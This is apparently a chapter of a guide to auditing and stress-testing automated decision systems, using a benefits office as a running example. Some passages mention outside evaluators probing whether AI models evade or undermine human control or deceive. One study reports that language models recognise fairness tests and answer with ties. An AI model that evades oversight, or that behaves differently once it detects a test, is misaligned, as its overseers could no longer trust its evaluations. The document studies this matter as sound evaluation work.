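*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a trade-off between internal auditors, who may have conflicts of interest, and external auditors, who may lack critical data. Both problems could arise at the benefits office. A campaign group might obtain the office's totals and work out that 1,400 of the 2,000 flagged applications contained no material error, but it couldn't learn from them that most of those 1,400 applicants were on weekly pay. An official with access to the files could find that out in an afternoon, but might need permission to disclose it.

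Galdon Clavell and Magaard think that people overrate access to the model. In their experience, an evaluator mostly needs to know what happened to the people a system scored, and can often learn this from outcome data, experiments and the public. They cite a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires that examined a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta. Working only from the published method, the laboratory found that the training data were contaminated. But some faults are almost invisible from outside. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a child-welfare model and found that the model was scoring 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Eticas could establish this because the client gave it broad access.

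An organisation can get some of the benefits of both internal and external assessment by using two assessors, for example an internal reviewer with full access and an outside one with a guaranteed right to publish. That right has to be agreed in advance, because an organisation that has read a damaging report has a strong incentive to claim that its contents are confidential.

### Canada's peer review

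Canada requires outside peer review for many federal automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets out the procedure for systems whose score on the government's risk questionnaire puts them at impact Level II or above.

1. The department that plans to use the system chooses the reviewers. It needs at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. They can come from government, universities, civil society, private firms or a government advisory board, and normally need five years' relevant experience.
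2. The reviewers declare any conflicts of interest. These include earlier work on the system, personal or institutional ties to the department, and payment for the review. If the department can't resolve a conflict, it has to find someone else.
3. The department hands over its completed questionnaire and supporting documents, which may include source code, bias tests and records of consultation. Reviewers should also get access to the model "where possible".
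4. The reviewers first check that the questionnaire supports the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they stop until the department has dealt with it. They then examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the system's readiness for use.
5. They write a report that separates major problems, which often need fixing before launch, from minor ones. Level IV systems need at least two independent reports.
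6. The department drafts a response, and a senior official considers it along with the report before launch. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use.

The fourth step partly makes up for the questionnaire's lenient treatment of unknown answers. A reviewer who sees that the benefits office does not know how the provider collected its data can challenge the answer before the low score takes effect. To limit conflicts of interest, the guide sensibly warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient, and suggests paying the reviewer's institution rather than the reviewer.

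The department still controls much of the procedure. It picks the reviewer, may pay for the review, and can publish a summary instead of the full text if it gives a reason such as security or intellectual property. Reviewers don't have to rerun any tests, and they can't stop a launch, because a department may reject their recommendations if it explains why. The Secretariat only encourages departments to publish that explanation. The guide suggests one to three months for a review, which would be long enough to check documents and rerun the main tests on the benefits office's tool, but too short to follow what happens to flagged applicants.

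The review is also hard to time. The Secretariat wants it late enough to examine the real system but early enough to fix problems, and a department that has announced a launch date will find it hard to fix a major problem. The benefits office could bring in its reviewer twice, first to comment on the test plan and then to look at the results.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI companies began admitting evaluators to their offices. The evaluators examine general-purpose models, looking mainly for dangerous abilities and signs that a model evades human control. The arrangements are still useful to anyone commissioning a review, because they show what an organisation may withhold even when it grants unusual access.

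Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators could instead read the company's documents. The nonprofit evaluator METR did this for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report. METR had a version containing five passages left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is more than most outsiders get, but METR could ask only about things it already knew or suspected.

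Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

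METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to tell readers whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it. This matters because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

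Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's access began, argues that this isn't enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Publishing the ties and the redactions helps readers judge METR's work, but the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is hard to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners, who are there by law.

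OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope, to find out whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

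Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the company has not kept the promise, although he welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned investigations. OpenAI did agree to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without a term like this, readers could mistake a check of one area for a check of the whole company.

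The benefits office could write similar terms into a contract with a university. The contract might allow redactions only for personal data and details that would help fraudsters, require the university to mark each redaction, and limit any delay to 30 days. The university would also be free to list anything it had requested but not received.

### The US tax inspector's findings

An inspector can check whether an organisation has records of the tests it describes. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reported on how the agency manages the risks of AI. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), the inspectors found documents describing the testing procedures for one of five AI uses, and no testing documents for the other four. IRS managers told them that staff had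 checked the data for these uses but had not prioritised written procedures.

A sample of five is too small to estimate a rate for the whole agency, and a missing document doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. But a new reviewer can't repeat an unrecorded test, and if the data change, nobody can tell whether its result still holds. The IRS accepted the findings and said it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use as of November 2026, about seven months after the federal deadline for documenting such work.

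*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. Members of the public could hardly have discovered the full count, because the IRS kept 65 of those uses out of its public inventory as too sensitive or exempt as research and development.

Inspectors have less power to make an agency follow their recommendations. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) recommended that the IRS speed up its new arrangements for overseeing AI. Nearly two years later, the inspectors found four uses without testing documents. TIGTA can publicly list its unmet recommendations, which embarrasses an agency but doesn't compel it to act.

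### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have it audited every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8.

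Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the documents as job applicants might. Of 391 employers, 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the share as under 5% of the employers the law covers, but the students could not tell which of the 391 it covered. Each employer judges for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and one that decides it doesn't has nothing to publish. The low figure could therefore reflect widespread law-breaking, a narrow definition, or both.

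The New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of its hiring software law in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software didn't reach the department. Complaints are also a poor way to enforce such a law because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

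The required test is also narrow. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that a tool can pass on overall ratios and still fail a particular group at a particular stage of hiring. The ratios also don't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. An employer could fully comply using software that chose candidates at random, whose ratios would be close to 1 for every group.

### How seldom anyone evaluates public systems in Latin America

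When no law requires an evaluation, it usually depends on someone offering to pay for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, often without learning who runs them or whether they are still in use. Across Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, they found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years. Several of these were about commercial services in India, and even if each had examined a different one of the 234 algorithms, they would have covered less than 9% of them.

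Eticas carried out some of the audits itself. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published one of them, on Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's precision was 67.9% for men and 39.3% for women, and it was also more likely to miss women in danger than men in danger.

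A Latin American ministry uses a child-welfare model to rank children by risk, and the international body that funded the model prompted an audit by Eticas. The model's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children across all possible thresholds. At the threshold in use, it flagged 73% of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. Such separations affect about 3 in every 1,000 children, and the system suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. On those figures, the system would suggest 5,000 alerts for every 100,000 children, and about 220 of those alerts would concern a child who was later separated. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it. The findings appeared only in 2026, without the country's name.

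Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that money is the main obstacle, since their audits were small and used public methods. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, and to secure the right to publish before anyone knows the results. They have an interest in this advice, because Eticas does such work and Galdon Clavell heads an association of algorithmic auditors. Their count also depends on their search and a strict definition of an audit. It leaves out, for example, a Chilean university group's assessments of more than a dozen public models, published as summaries. But a broader definition would still leave most of the 234 systems without a published evaluation. The child-welfare audit is also good evidence that paying for an evaluation isn't enough if the client can keep it from being published.

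### Questions to ask about a reviewer

Anyone relying on a review can put these questions to the reviewer and the organisation that arranged it, and can learn something even from a refusal to answer.

- Who chose the reviewer, who paid, and does the reviewer hope for more work from them?
- Has the reviewer worked on the system, or do they have money, colleagues or close friends at the provider or deployer?
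- Who decided what the review would cover, and what did they leave out?
- Did the reviewer examine the version and the decision threshold that the deployer actually uses?
- Did the reviewer rerun any tests, or only read the organisation's account of them?
- Did the reviewer see what happened to people after the system flagged them, and talk to any of those people or to the staff who handled their cases?
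- What did the reviewer ask for and not get?
- Who could cut or delay the report, on what grounds, and does the published version mark every cut?
- Who has to respond to the findings, and by what date?
- Did the official who signed the risk acceptance read the full report or only a summary, and who wrote the summary?

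## Designing the stress tests

The assessor can use five kinds of test to cover most of the faults that matter in a decision system.

| Kind of test | What the tester varies | What the tester measures | What failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | Which people's results to count | Error rates for each subgroup | Errors that fall mostly on some people |
| Shifted data | Where, when or from whom the cases come | Change in error rates from the ordinary test | Reliance on clues that hold only in the original data |
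| Paired cases | One feature of a single case | How often the output changes, and in which direction | Dependence on something that should not matter |
| Format changes | How staff or software record the same facts | Share of decisions that change | Decisions that turn on paperwork |
| Threshold moves | The decision threshold | Share of people whose result changes | A crowd of people close to the line |

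### Equal scores, different models

Models with equal held-out accuracy can behave differently under stress because high accuracy alone doesn't determine much of a model's behavior. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and their 2020 experiments indicate how large the hidden differences can be.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies named the right object 75.9% of the time on average, and their scores were typically within about 0.1 percentage points of that average. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the typical distance from the average rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. ResNet-50 is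 long out of date, so these percentages can't be used to judge today's image models. But a larger model, pretrained on far more images, showed the same pattern in 2020, which suggests that scale alone doesn't remove the problem.

D'Amour and colleagues' hospital experiment is closer to a decision system. They trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from patients' records, which all did about equally well on the ordinary test. They then changed the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests that doctors don't need for diagnosing kidney injury. Performance fell, much more for some versions than for others. The models had partly learned the hospital's routines, such as when doctors order which tests, and some relied on them more than others. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so removing this weakness would not have reduced accuracy.

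A more recent study found that models with similar accuracy mostly agreed in their predictions. Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to estimate whether a released prisoner will return to prison. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two of these models, picked at random, gave the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of them. Most disagreements concerned people with scores close to the threshold. The models also had to meet other conditions, such as never raising a score because of progress in rehabilitation, which probably made them more alike than requiring accuracy alone would have.

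Still, 9% of the 1,881 people released that year is about 170 people whose prediction depends on which of two equally good models the prison uses. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, so that doubt counts in the prisoner's favour. The prison would then miss more people who will reoffend.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) recommends that providers retrain their models several times, count how often the versions conflict over each person, and pass the counts on to deployers. The benefits office could ask its provider for ten retrained versions and run last year's applications through all of them. Suppose the current tool flags 2,000 applications, and for 1,500 of them at least nine of the ten versions agree. The other 500 applicants got a letter partly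 because of randomness in the model's training, and the office could reasonably decide to leave them alone.

### Results by subgroup

A tester can measure results by subgroup without creating new cases. She sorts the existing cases by age, sex, type of work or anything else on record, then calculates the true positive rate, false positive rate and precision for each group at the threshold the office will use.

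It is hard to know which groups to test, since a fault may appear only among people with a particular pair of characteristics. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, examined models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The models' errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either one alone. But a tester can't simply check every combination. Four age bands, two sexes, five pay patterns and six kinds of household already make 240 groups, many with only a few people in them.

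Li and colleagues instead calculate the worst average result that any sufficiently large subgroup could have, without naming the subgroup beforehand. The tester chooses a smallest share of the population, α, and a loss, which is a number for how bad each output is. The measure is:

*W*(α) = the maximum, over all subgroups *G* with a share of at least α, of E[*m*(*Z*) | *G*]

Here *Z* stands for the characteristics that may define a subgroup, *m*(*Z*) is the expected loss for people with those characteristics, and E[… | *G*] is the average over the people in *G*. The formula looks as if the tester has to search through endless subgroups, but it has a simple solution. She ranks everyone by expected loss, from worst to best, and averages the expected loss over the worst share α:

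*W*(α) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α *q*(*t*) d*t*

where *q*(*t*) is the expected loss of the person who stands a share *t* of the way down the list.

In the benefits office, let the loss be 1 when the tool flags a correct application and 0 when it doesn't, so that the average loss among the 19,000 correct applications is the false positive rate. Suppose that weekly-paid people with more than one job submit 10% of these applications and face a false positive rate of 29%, while everyone else faces 5%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 29% = 7.4%, the figure the office already had. The worst-case figures are very different:

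| Smallest share α | Who is in the worst subgroup | Worst average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Only people who face 29% | 29% |
| 20% | Half face 29%, half face 5% | 17% |
| 50% | A fifth face 29%, the rest 5% | 9.8% |
| 100% | Everyone | 7.4% |

The tester can also start with a limit on the false positive rate and find the smallest share of applicants at which the worst average stays within it. If the office decides that no sizeable group should face a rate above 10%, that share is 48% in this example. This is a poor result, because the office can promise an acceptable rate only to groups that make up about half of the applicants or more.

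The ranking has to use expected losses, because actual losses would make any tool look terrible. For example, the 7.4% of applicants whom the tool wrongly flagged have, by definition, a false positive rate of 100%. Li and colleagues therefore split the data. They use one part to train a second model that predicts the loss from the characteristics *Z*, and the other part to calculate the worst average, with a correction for the second model's errors.

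They suggest choosing α from the smallest group the organisation wants to protect. In the warfarin data on 4,788 patients, the smallest racial group among people aged 50 or over made up about 5%. At that share, the worst average loss was up to six times the overall average for all four kinds of model they compared. The measure still helped in choosing between the models, because it showed that the simplest one, a linear formula, was about as good as the others even for the worst-served patients.

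### Shifted data

The easiest way to test for distribution shift is to hold back cases by source instead of at random. The benefits office could ask the provider to build the model on applications up to 2024 and test it on those from 2025, or to leave out one town and test the model there. D'Amour and colleagues similarly tested ten eye-disease models, which differed only in an arbitrary starting point, on photographs from a type of camera not used for any of the training images. The models' results varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test.

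If the tester has no cases from the new conditions, she can sometimes give more weight to existing cases that would become more common. Suppose weekly-paid work spreads until people with several weekly-paid jobs make up 20% of correct applications instead of 10%. If the error rates within each group and the number of applications stay the same, the overall false positive rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 29% = 9.8%, which means about 1,860 needless checks a year instead of 1,400.

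*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) extends this idea to changes in how people behave. In one example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. The order is a useful predictor only as long as doctors mostly test patients who seem ill. The tester specifies how much doctors' ordering habits could plausibly change, reweights the existing records to match, and searches within those limits for the change that most harms the model's performance. If some records need very large weights, the estimate depends on a handful of patients and becomes unreliable, so the paper uses an approximation that works best for small shifts.

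Reweighting can't produce cases unlike any in the data, so testers often alter existing cases. In medical imaging they usually blur the image or change its brightness or contrast, but a new scanner may change images in quite different ways. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to redraw a patient's image as if another scanner had taken it, while keeping the anatomy largely the same. They then checked whether results on the redrawn images predicted results on real ones, which few testers do.

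One study trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one make of scanner, then measured how much their performance changed on redrawn images, on images with the usual simple alterations, and on real X-rays from another make of scanner, matched by patients' age and how many had pneumonia. Across 18 classifiers, the changes on redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the changes on real X-rays, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. The highest correlation for any of the simple alterations was 0.30.

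The 0.93 correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. Performance fell on one make of scanner and rose on the other, so a simulation that got only those two directions right would show a strong correlation. A stricter measure, of whether the redrawn images put the results in the right order, gave 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for the best simple alteration. On mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the redrawn images nearly always showed the right direction but understated how far performance fell, especially for one scanner. A hospital could therefore use such a test as a warning that performance will drop on a new scanner, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate the size of the drop.

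The method also needs images from the new scanner, because the generative model has to learn what they look like. The images don't need to come with diagnoses, which are the expensive part to collect. The method can't be used for a scanner that no hospital has used yet.

### Paired cases

In a paired test, the tester makes two versions of a case that differ in one feature and compares the outputs. This is the most direct way to find out whether a feature affects a decision, but changing only one feature is hard. To find out whether being paid weekly raises an applicant's score, the benefits office has to replace 12 monthly payslips with 52 weekly ones that add up to the same income. If it changes only the label from "monthly" to "weekly", it creates an applicant who could not exist, and the tool's score for that applicant means little.

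Suppose the office makes 500 such pairs. The tool flags only the weekly version in 40 of them and only the monthly version in 5, and treats both versions alike in the rest. Weekly pay raises the chance of a flag by (40 − 5) ÷ 500, or 7 percentage points. The tester should report both counts as well as the difference, because 40 pairs in each direction would give a difference of zero even though the pay pattern had changed 80 decisions.

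Names and wording need similar care when a language model makes the decision. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests for gender bias in how language models rank the urgency of emergency patients, uses several versions of each case. One changes "female" to "male" but keeps the name, another replaces the name with one from the same gender and racial group, and a third removes name and gender but keeps age. The second version is a control. If replacing Keisha with Aaliyah changes the urgency as often as changing the gender does, the model is unstable rather than biased by gender. The study also leaves out conditions such as pregnancy, where changing the gender would make no medical sense. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase about the patient's circumstances to a case and compares the model's answer with its answer to the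 original case. This design would also need a neutral phrase as a control, since any added text might change the answer.

The largest recent test of this kind, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), used invented pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real American job adverts. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026 each assessed 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview.

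The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, returned a yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 newer models, several showed no clear gap, and the others favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. An employer who relied on a published test of a 2023 model would therefore be wrong about which group its current model favours.

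The gap also understates how much the names mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but that doesn't help the candidates who were rejected. Without a control like the one in *EQUITRIAGE*, it's hard to tell how many of those answers depended on race and how many would have changed with any new name.

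Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined how much such results depend on how the tester asks. They sent five language models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. The models rated people one at a time, gave a yes or no, or ranked four people. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

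Before trusting a result of "no difference", the researchers planted biases of known size in the rankings to see whether their method would find them, a check worth copying. The method recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large biases in these five models, but weak evidence against small ones. This also makes its findings easier to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who used far more job adverts and mostly different models, and mostly found gaps of about a point or less in the newer models.

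The other check was to ask the models what they thought a request was for. When all four candidates had the same CV, the models usually recognised a fairness test and always declared a tie. They also declared ties when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties aren't evidence of how they treat race. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing strong and weak CVs, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. In the disguised test, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race. An employer who uses a language model to rank applicants should shuffle the list and run it again.

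Both studies used names as the only sign of race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute and may also suggest class or age. Other signals can matter more than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. A benefits office that uses a language model to read applicants' letters should therefore test it with letters that vary in spelling and phrasing as well as name.

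### Format changes, threshold moves and the RISED verdicts

A format change alters how a person's information is recorded but, unlike a paired case, changes nothing about the person. For example, one office records income by the month and another by the year, or a software update replaces blank fields with zeros. The tester applies the change to every case in the test set and counts how many decisions change. For a threshold move, she keeps the cases the same, raises or lowers the decision threshold, and again counts how many people get a different result.

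In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) combine both tests with a comparison of subgroups, and add checks on speed and on whether scores match patients' needs. They designed the method for medical decision systems and also tried it on credit and income data. For the main tests, the tester sets a limit in advance and calculates a range of plausible values for the result. The system passes if the whole range lies within the limit and fails if the whole range lies outside it. If the range includes the limit, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the tester needs more cases.

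Under the default limits, harmless input changes must flip fewer than 5% of decisions, the ranking scores of the best and worst subgroups must differ by at most 0.05, and threshold changes must alter at most 10% of results. The ranking score runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a model that always ranks people with the condition above people without it.

| Data | Records | Input changes | Subgroup gap | Threshold moves |
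|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | 10,000 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| US hospital readmissions, 1999–2008 | 99,492 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| US health survey, 2024 | 9,747 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| US health survey with laboratory tests, 2021–2023 | 4,096 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |

The "inconclusive" verdict is the most useful part of the method, because an organisation under pressure to launch will tend to treat an unclear result as a pass. The subgroup failures are also informative, because a model with a gap of 0.262 may be useful for some patients and close to guesswork for others.

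A deployer should test only thresholds that it might use. Bellibatlu and colleagues vary the threshold between 0.10 and 0.90 and report the largest change anywhere in that range, which makes the threshold failures look more worrying than they are. For the invented patients, the largest change came from lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10, which few hospitals would do. Moving it by 0.05 in either direction changed only about 2% of results. All six sets of real data also passed a separate check on how many people score within 0.05 of the threshold.

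The choice of denominator for the flip rate also needs thought. If the benefits office lowers its threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 and flags 3,500 applications instead of 2,000, the result changes for 1,500 of 20,000 applicants, or 7.5%, which is within the 10% limit. But the number of people who get a letter rises by 75%. Flip rates over the whole population look small whenever a system flags few people, and a tool that flagged nobody would have a flip rate of zero for almost any change to its input.

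The default limits are conventions, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge, and each organisation should set its own before it sees any results. The benefits office might write that the tool fails if any subgroup of at least 10% has a false positive rate above 15%, if reformatting the payslips flips more than 1% of decisions, or if more than a quarter of the flags disappear when the threshold rises by 0.02. The tool fails the first of these tests, because the figures above include a subgroup with a false positive rate of 29%.

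### Testing a purchased system without its code

Deployers often buy a system whose provider won't let them see the code. They can still run most of these tests, which require only inputs and outputs. Gao and colleagues accessed all 14 of their models through online interfaces available to any paying customer.

The benefits office could proceed like this:

1. It asks for a test copy of the tool that gives the score as well as the flag. A score that moves from 0.50 to 0.69 is a warning that the flag alone would hide.
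2. It runs a few hundred of last month's applications through the copy and compares the scores with those on file. If they differ, the copy is not the version in use, and further tests on it are worth little.
3. It sends some applications twice without any change. Ordinary scoring formulas should give the same answer both times, but language models may not, even with their settings fixed. Any variation here is the background against which the office has to judge every other result.
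4. It changes real applications in one respect at a time to make paired cases and format changes, and keeps every input and output with the date and version.
5. It joins the scores on file to the outcomes of officials' checks, and calculates error rates for each subgroup.

The office doesn't need the test copy for the last step. Thams and colleagues point out that their method uses only a record of the losses, and the same is true of reweighting in general and the worst-subgroup measure. A spreadsheet with each applicant's characteristics, score and true outcome is enough. The true outcomes are the hard part to collect, because they have to include those for a random sample of unflagged applications.

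Some tests need the provider's help. The office can't retrain the model with different random seeds or leave a year out of its training data, but it can ask the provider to do both and to hand over the individual scores, so that the office can do the counting itself. It should ask before signing the contract, which should also allow it to send as many test cases as it needs and to show the results to an independent reviewer. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, and a public body should think hard before accepting such a term.

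### Unimagined failures and unlikely worst cases

Evidence supports the objection that testers find only the failures they think of. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one stress test often did little to predict its result on another, so passing ten tests is weak evidence that a model will pass an eleventh. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation* reports that choices in designing a test can change its conclusions. For example, in *RISED*, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered the records of invented patients. Adding random noise flipped up to 10% of the model's decisions, while stretching ages by either 5% or 6% flipped fewer than 5%. The model failed because of the noise, but it would have passed if the testers had changed only the ages.

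The worst-subgroup measure helps a little, since the tester doesn't have to guess which group will do badly. But she still has to choose the characteristics, and she can't use the measure to find a group that the data don't describe. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that good coverage requires knowledge of the field, and in the benefits office much of that knowledge belongs to people who have never trained a model. Complaints, successful appeals and an hour with the staff who answer the phone will suggest tests that developers might not think of. The objection still holds in part, because stress tests can't show that a system has no faults, so the office still needs a pilot.

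The opposite objection is that testers may reject a good system over a worst case that never occurs. Thams and colleagues give an extreme example based on their laboratory-test model. A tester who looks for the worst 20% of cases with no further limits can end up with a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital works like that, so a model that fails there may still be good. Thams and colleagues suggest first limiting how far each of the hospital's habits could change, then searching for the worst case within those limits.

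Worst-case results can be a better guide to future performance than averages. Li and colleagues compared four models that classify satellite images by land use. On images from 2013 and earlier, all four were about 60% accurate. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT did much better on the worst subgroups. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%. Someone who chose by average loss would therefore have picked a model that was less accurate on the later images. This is a single comparison, though, and CLIP WiSE-FT was still wrong about most of the African images.

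The objection is much weaker for subgroups than for shifts, because a change in doctors' habits might not happen, while the tenth of applicants who face a false positive rate of 29% have already applied. There are 1,900 people in that group, and about 550 of them get a needless letter every year.

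## Reading the results: two tests of police facial recognition in Essex

Essex Police, which covers a county east of London, had two outside teams test its facial recognition software. One team found that the software recognised about half of the people it was supposed to find, and that it recognised Black people more often than others. The other found that it recognised nearly nine in ten, with no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups.

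Live facial recognition helps police choose whom to stop. A camera on a marked van films the street, and software compares each passing face with photos on a watchlist of people who are wanted, missing, at risk or subject to a court order. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score reaches the decision threshold, the system alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures before officers approach anyone. Here the true positive rate is the share of watchlisted passers-by whom the system recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of other passers-by who trigger an alert. Essex Police began regular use in August 2024, with a threshold of 55 out of 100.

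### The 2025 equality assessment

British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies could affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its use of live facial recognition, and that public bodies must make reasonable enquiries about effects they don't yet know. Essex Police wrote an equality impact assessment to meet the duty. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained it through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported in May 2025 that much of the assessment's evidence came from the software's supplier or concerned other software.

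The assessment said the threshold would be "0.6 or above", on the grounds that false alerts fell evenly across groups at that level. That finding came from the National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, which had tested NEC software for the police forces in London and South Wales. Essex Police had bought software from Corsight, an Israeli company. Each company's software scores faces on its own scale, so the NEC result does not show what threshold would be fair for Corsight's software.

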